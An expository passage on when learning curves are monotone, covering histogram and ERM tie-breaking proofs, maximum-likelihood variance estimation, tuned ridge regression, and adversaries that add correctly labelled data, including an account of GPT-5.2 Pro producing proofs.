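Classification with the 0–1 loss needs a different proof because that loss is not convex. A histogram rule divides the inputs into fixed cells and predicts the majority label in each. Suppose 30% of the labels in one cell are 1, so the best prediction there is 0. If the rule breaks ties at random, its expected error in that cell is 0.5 with no examples, 0.42 with one or two, and 0.386 with three or four. The expected error in a cell never rises as the cell gains examples, and a new training example either lands in the cell or leaves it unchanged. Summing over the cells shows that the rule is monotone for every distribution,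 including those with noisy labels.

With k cells, this rule is an ERM for the class of all 2ᵏ ways to label them, which has VC dimension k. The earlier learner with the alternating default was also an ERM for such a class, with two cells, but it was not monotone. The proof also requires the cells to stay fixed. A rule that redraws them as data arrive, as Pestov's does, needs further safeguards.

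### One correct hypothesis for each example

The vote within a single cell is a special case of the lemma that Bousquet and colleagues use in their wrapper. By that lemma, an ERM that breaks ties at random is monotone for any finite class in which every possible example agrees with exactly one hypothesis. Pestov had proved the two-label case for odd sample sizes.

Suppose a component can end up in one of three states, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the class consists of three constant rules, one predicting each state. The risks of these rules are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. The ERM returns the rule whose state appears most often in the sample. Its expected risk is 0.667 with no data, 0.620 after one or two examples, and 0.604 after three.

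The proof compares learning from n + 1 examples with learning from n by deleting one example at random from the larger sample. The examples are independent draws from one distribution, so the remaining n examples form an ordinary sample of that size. The proof then considers two cases.

1. Several rules are tied for the lead after n + 1 examples. Deleting a vote for any other rule changes nothing. Deleting a vote for one of the leaders removes that rule from the tie. The leaders have equally many votes, so each is equally likely to drop out, and the average risk of those that remain is the same, on average, as before the deletion.

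2. One rule leads alone. The last example then made a difference only if it broke a tie. Before it arrived, the ERM chose among the tied rules with equal probability. The rule that wins the tie-breaking vote is more likely to be one that is often right, because its chance of winning is proportional to its probability of being right. If the first two rules are tied, for instance, their average risk is 0.6. The tie-breaking vote goes to the first with probability 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, which lowers the expected risk to 0.575.

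The second case holds in general by Chebyshev's sum inequality, which implies that a weighted average is at most the plain average when the larger weights fall on the smaller numbers. Here the weights are the probabilities of being right and the numbers are the risks, so a higher risk always gets a smaller weight. The first case leaves the expected risk unchanged, and the second cannot raise it.

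Both steps fail when one example can agree with several hypotheses, as in the earlier class of three hypotheses, two of which were right on type A and wrong on type B. After one example of each type, all three hypotheses are tied with one vote each. Deleting the type A example leaves the good hypothesis alone in the lead, while deleting the type B example leaves the two bad ones tied for the lead. The average risk is 0.633 before the deletion and 0.5 after it, so the extra example raises the average risk here.

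### Does every learnable class have a monotone ERM?

Bousquet and colleagues end their paper by asking which classes have a monotone ERM. As far as they knew in 2022, nobody had even settled whether every learnable class has one.

Some classes have a monotone empirical risk minimiser (ERM). The lemma proves this for every class of two hypotheses, because examples on which the two agree affect both equally, and the label of every other example matches exactly one of them. The histogram argument proves it for the class of all labellings of a finite set of cells. For realizable problems, the Closure algorithm gives a monotone ERM for every finite intersection-closed class, such as the conjunctions.

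A proof that some class has no monotone ERM would have to show that every tie-breaking rule fails, including rules that are random or depend on the whole sample. A proof that every learnable class has one could not use the wrapper's decreasing noise, because an ERM must always return a hypothesis with the lowest empirical risk. Under the squared loss, not every learnable class has a monotone ERM, since the gauge samples leave no choice of slope. Under the 0–1 loss, ties are common in small samples and allow much more freedom in choosing a hypothesis.

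### Maximum likelihood with a correct model

The other way to get monotonicity is to restrict the distributions instead of the class. A probability model is correctly specified if one of its members is the distribution that produced the data. When maximum likelihood estimates the variance of a normal distribution with mean 0, its expected loss can rise with the sample size if the model is misspecified. Sellke and Yin published the answer to the 2019 open problem, which is that the expected loss never rises if the model is correctly specified.

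Let v be the true variance and v̂ the estimate, which is the average of the squared observations. The excess log loss of the fitted distribution on new data is

½[ ln(v̂/v) + v/v̂ − 1 ].

Averaging this over samples of size n gives

½[ ψ(n/2) − ln(n/2) ] + 1/(n − 2), for n of 3 or more,

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. For one or two observations, the expected loss is infinite. All the observations may happen to lie very close to zero, in which case the fitted distribution is so narrow that it gives typical new data almost no density.

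The formula does not depend on v, so the learning curve is the same for every normal distribution with mean 0. The curve falls as n grows. Its first term is negative and rises towards zero at a rate below 1/(n(n − 2)), but 1/(n − 2) falls faster, at a rate of 1/(n − 2)².

The excess log loss is also called the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average log ratio of the true density to the fitted density, taken over data from the true distribution, which is why it measures loss on new data. The reverse KL divergence swaps the two distributions, so it averages over data from the fitted one.

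| Observations | Forward KL (expected excess loss) | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 0.635 |
| 2 | infinite | 0.289 |
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.184 |
| 4 | 0.365 | 0.135 |
| 5 | 0.227 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| 20 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.0052 | 0.0050 |

The same result holds for normally distributed vectors in d dimensions with an unknown covariance matrix. The expected loss becomes finite at d + 2 observations if the mean is known, or d + 3 if it is unknown, and falls with each further observation. The result also holds for the scale of a gamma distribution with known shape, which includes exponential waiting times.

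These theorems are consistent with peaking. Linear regression with normal inputs and normal noise is a case of the covariance model, so with 20 inputs and one output the theorem covers 21-dimensional vectors. Its guarantee starts at 23 examples, just beyond the peak. The rise towards the peak happens at sample sizes where the maximum likelihood loss is infinite, and the definition that Sellke and Yin use excludes those sizes.

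### Diminishing returns and the reverse divergence

Sellke and Yin also report a stronger property, complete monotonicity. For the variance estimate, the fourth observation lowers the expected loss by 0.451, the fifth by 0.138 and the sixth by 0.065. These gains are all positive and shrink each time, the amounts by which they shrink also get smaller, and so on through all higher differences. They prove this by writing the learning curve as a constant plus a mixture of decaying exponentials e⁻ⁿᵗ with positive weights, since every such mixture has this property.

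A monotone learner need not have diminishing returns from each additional example. Under the midpoint rule for temperature cut-offs, the second test leaves the loss unchanged and the third lowers it by 0.016, so the loss curve is monotone but not completely monotone.

For the reverse KL divergence, the leave-one-out argument for averages shows that maximum likelihood is monotone in exponential families whenever the estimate exists. In these models, which include the normal, gamma, Poisson and binomial distributions, the likelihood depends on the data only through the averages of certain statistics. Maximum likelihood sets the expected values of those statistics equal to their sample averages. The reverse divergence is a convex function of these averages, so by Jensen's inequality its expected value does not increase with more data.

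This argument does not apply to the forward divergence, because that divergence is convex in v̂ only up to twice the true variance. The limited convex range also helps explain the misspecified example with observations of 0.1 and 1, where one rare observation among ten pushes the estimate far outside it. On the same data, the expected reverse divergence, measured from the best-fitting normal distribution, falls with every observation while the expected log loss rises. Whether the learner counts as monotone therefore depends on which divergence is used, and only the forward divergence measures the loss on new data.

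The forward divergence is infinite at every sample size for Poisson and binomial data. A Poisson sample can be all zeros, and the fitted model then gives every other count zero probability.

### How GPT-5.2 Pro found the proofs

An unreleased version of GPT-5.2 Pro that could think for longer was given the one-dimensional question and proved the result for any number of dimensions. Given that proof, the public version extended the result to an unknown mean and to the reverse divergence, and then, after further questions, to general exponential families. The unreleased version also added, unprompted, a complete monotonicity result for the one-dimensional case, which the public version generalised too.

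Sellke and Yin then tested the public model without the first proof. It solved the original problem on its first attempt and reproduced the other main results after three short follow-up prompts. The two researchers suggested no proof strategies. They asked natural follow-up questions, checked the arguments, edited the text and wrote the introduction. They found one mistake, a reversed inequality, which did not affect anything that depended on it.

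### Averaging over a correct prior

Bayesian learners have a much more general guarantee, but it applies to the average loss over problems. If the true distribution is drawn from a known prior, a learner that minimises its expected loss under that prior given the data achieves the lowest possible average loss. That loss cannot rise with more data because, as in the minimax argument, the learner could always ignore the last example. The argument works for any loss and does not require a learnable class.

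Nakkiran and colleagues stress that we can't infer anything from this about any one problem. The earlier coin example illustrates this, with a learner that starts from a uniform prior over the probability of heads. The table gives the learner's expected log loss.

| Flips | Fair coin | Coin with 90% heads | Average over the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.752 | 0.530 | 0.637 |
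| 2 | 0.765 | 0.460 | 0.606 |
| 3 | 0.764 | 0.423 | 0.587 |

The gains on biased coins outweigh the early losses on fair ones, as long as biased coins are as common as the prior assumes. If every coin in the workshop is fair, the first column shows the actual learning curve, and the guarantee does not help.

### Ridge regression with the best penalty

In one setting, the Bayesian guarantee does carry over to each individual problem. Nakkiran and colleagues study linear regression with d independent, normally distributed inputs of equal variance and normal noise of constant variance σ². They prove that ridge regression is monotone for every set of true weights if it uses the best penalty λ for each sample size. With inputs of variance 1, that penalty is the same at every sample size:

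λ = dσ² / (sum of the squared true weights).

The Bayesian argument gives a short proof. If a prior draws each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², then, as *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* (2026) notes, suitably tuned ridge regression is the posterior mean, which is Bayes-optimal under squared loss. Its loss averaged over the prior therefore cannot rise with more data. Because the inputs are distributed the same way in every direction, the expected loss of ridge is a linear function of the sum of the squared true weights. The average over the prior therefore equals the loss for any single set of weights whose squares add up to dτ², so that loss cannot rise either.

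Nakkiran and colleagues use a more direct proof. They show that the expected excess risk is the average of

σ²/(γ₁² + λ) + … + σ²/(γ_d² + λ),

where the singular values γᵢ measure how strongly the sample covers each of d perpendicular directions. Adding an example cannot lower any singular value, so no term can grow.

For the earlier problem with 20 inputs, noise of variance 1 and squared weights that sum to 1, the best penalty is 20, which removes the peak.

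| Examples | Excess risk, least squares | Excess risk, ridge with λ = 20 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.61 | 0.78 |
| 20 | infinite | 0.62 |
| 40 | 1.05 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Nakkiran and colleagues also prove that any penalty larger than the best one keeps the curve monotone, but a smaller one may not. This agrees with the earlier example, where the load was always 1, the readings had mean 0, and ridge made things worse. The best penalty in that example is infinite, so any finite penalty is too small.

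The theorem assumes that the learner uses the best penalty, which depends on the noise and on the size of the true weights. In practice, people choose the penalty using held-out data, and the proof does not cover errors in that choice.

### Inputs with unequal variances

The short proof assumes that the input distribution is the same in every direction. If some inputs vary more than others, tuned ridge regression is still Bayes-optimal under the same prior, so its loss averaged over that prior still cannot rise. But the loss for a particular set of weights now depends on their direction as well as their size, so it can differ from the average, and the guarantee no longer applies to each individual problem. Ridge may not even be the best shrinkage method for a given set of weights. *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* shows that, in the large-sample limit, no ridge penalty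 achieves the lowest risk in a broader family of shrinkage methods unless the variances of the inputs and the strength of the signal match in a particular way.

Nakkiran and colleagues nevertheless conjecture that tuned ridge is monotone for normal inputs with any covariance matrix. In one of their experiments, 15 of the 30 inputs had ten times the variance of the others. The loss of unregularised regression peaked twice, near 15 and 30 examples, but the loss of tuned ridge fell steadily when averaged over 5,000 trials. They also prove monotonicity for a penalty adapted to the covariance of the inputs, which an engineer could estimate from unlabelled data.

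*Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization* (Patil and Du, 2023) proves a large-sample version of the conjecture, in which the number of inputs and the number of examples grow together. Under some regularity conditions, the limiting risk of tuned ridge never rises as the number of examples per input increases. This result concerns a limit, while the original conjecture compares n with n + 1 examples at every finite size.

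*Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) extends the result to test data that differ from the training data. In its experiment on handwritten digits under several kinds of shift, the risk of tuned ridge fell as the sample grew from 25 to 200 examples. It also proves that ridge with a poorly chosen penalty is generally not monotone, even when all inputs have equal variance.

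All these results for tuned ridge also need some condition on the noise, as the earlier counterexample with one clean and one noisy kind of input shows.

### Correct examples that are not independent

All these results assume that each new example is an independent draw from the same distribution. But people often notice a gap in their sample and collect or copy examples to fill it. These new examples are not independent of the old ones, even if all their labels are correct.

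Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, study the worst case. The learner's data begin as n independent examples of a realizable problem. An adversary who knows the true hypothesis and the distribution then inspects this clean sample and adds any examples at all, so long as their labels are correct. The learner receives everything in random order and cannot tell which examples are which. Its risk still refers to new examples from the original distribution. (The adversary is "monotone" because the additions ought only to help; the word does not refer to the learning curve.)

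Adding correct examples can make a learned temperature cut-off less accurate. The midpoint rule is accurate because its errors on the two sides partly cancel. An adversary can reduce this cancellation by adding one correct test almost exactly at the true cut-off, on the side where the nearest test is already closer. With uniform temperatures and a large sample, this raises the expected risk from about 0.5/n to 0.75/n. No correct example can raise the upper-end rule's risk, because none can enlarge its region of error. However, its expected risk is about 1/n, which is higher than the midpoint rule's even after the adversary's addition.

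### What the additions do to PAC guarantees

Any ERM keeps its standard guarantee, a risk of order d ln(n/d)/n for a class of VC dimension d, no matter how many examples are added to the n clean ones. A hypothesis that fits the whole data set also fits the clean examples, and the PAC bound for those examples covers every hypothesis that fits them.

More refined learners normally improve on this by removing the logarithm, but they can lose that advantage. Several of them train an ERM on different parts of the data and take a majority vote. Suppose there are 100 equally common types of component, and all of them fail. The class contains the rule "all fail" and, for each type, a rule that only this type works. After 300 tests, about five types are typically still missing from the sample. The adversary picks one of these and adds copies of an artificial example that every rule labels correctly.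 An ERM can choose the rule that only the missing type works whenever its data includes that example. This rule fits all the data but is wrong on 1% of components.

In an ordinary sample, the vote would offer some protection because mistakes on different parts of the data would seldom coincide, but the added example makes them coincide. Larsen and colleagues prove that a constant number of additions can bring back the logarithm for the known optimal learners of this kind. With a vote among three parts, for example, about six copies suffice. The ERM in this illustration is contrived, but they also give a construction that works when the ERM picks at random among the hypotheses that fit the data.

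The one-inclusion graph algorithm does much worse. If the label of each of n + 1 points is hidden in turn, the algorithm mispredicts at most d of them, where d is the VC dimension of the class. Its expected risk is therefore at most d/(n + 1) when the test point is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. An adversary who has seen the clean sample can break this symmetry. For a class of VC dimension 1, adding n well-chosen examples to n clean ones can keep the algorithm's expected error at ¼. If the adversary must choose the additions without seeing the sample, the original bound still holds.

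### Which classes are immune?

*When Does More Correct Data Hurt?* (Johny, 2026) reports a result by Mehrotra that adding correct data can make a problem harder for every learner, even though the original n clean examples are still in the data set. For every VC dimension d of 2 or more, there are classes on which no learner can guarantee an expected error below the order of d ln(en/d)/n against an adversary who adds such data.

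Other classes are immune to the adversary's additions. Johny calls a learner insertion-stable if it ignores the order of the examples and if adding correctly labelled ones can never enlarge its region of error. The adversary's additions therefore never raise its risk in any run. The Closure algorithm is insertion-stable, so for intersection-closed classes its expected error stays below (21d + 34)/n, however many examples the adversary adds. In realizable problems, an independent new example is also correctly labelled, so every insertion-stable learner is monotone.

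The VC dimension does not determine which classes are immune. Johny compares two classes of VC dimension 2. One contains every rule that labels at most two inputs as 1. On this class, Closure labels an input 1 only if the sample contains it with that label, so each added example either removes an error or changes nothing, and the expected error stays below 76/n. The other class, which Mehrotra built from finite geometry, forces an error of at least ln(en)/(30n) on every learner. The rates differ, but the constants are so loose that the second bound exceeds the first only beyond about 10⁹⁹⁰ examples, so the proofs do not show that the difference matters at practical sample sizes.

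Insertion stability alone does not make a learner good, since a learner that always returns the same hypothesis is also insertion-stable. On Mehrotra's class, no insertion-stable learner attains the best rate for clean data. Johny leaves open whether an insertion-stable learner can attain that rate for classifiers with a flat boundary, which include the linear models that engineers use most.
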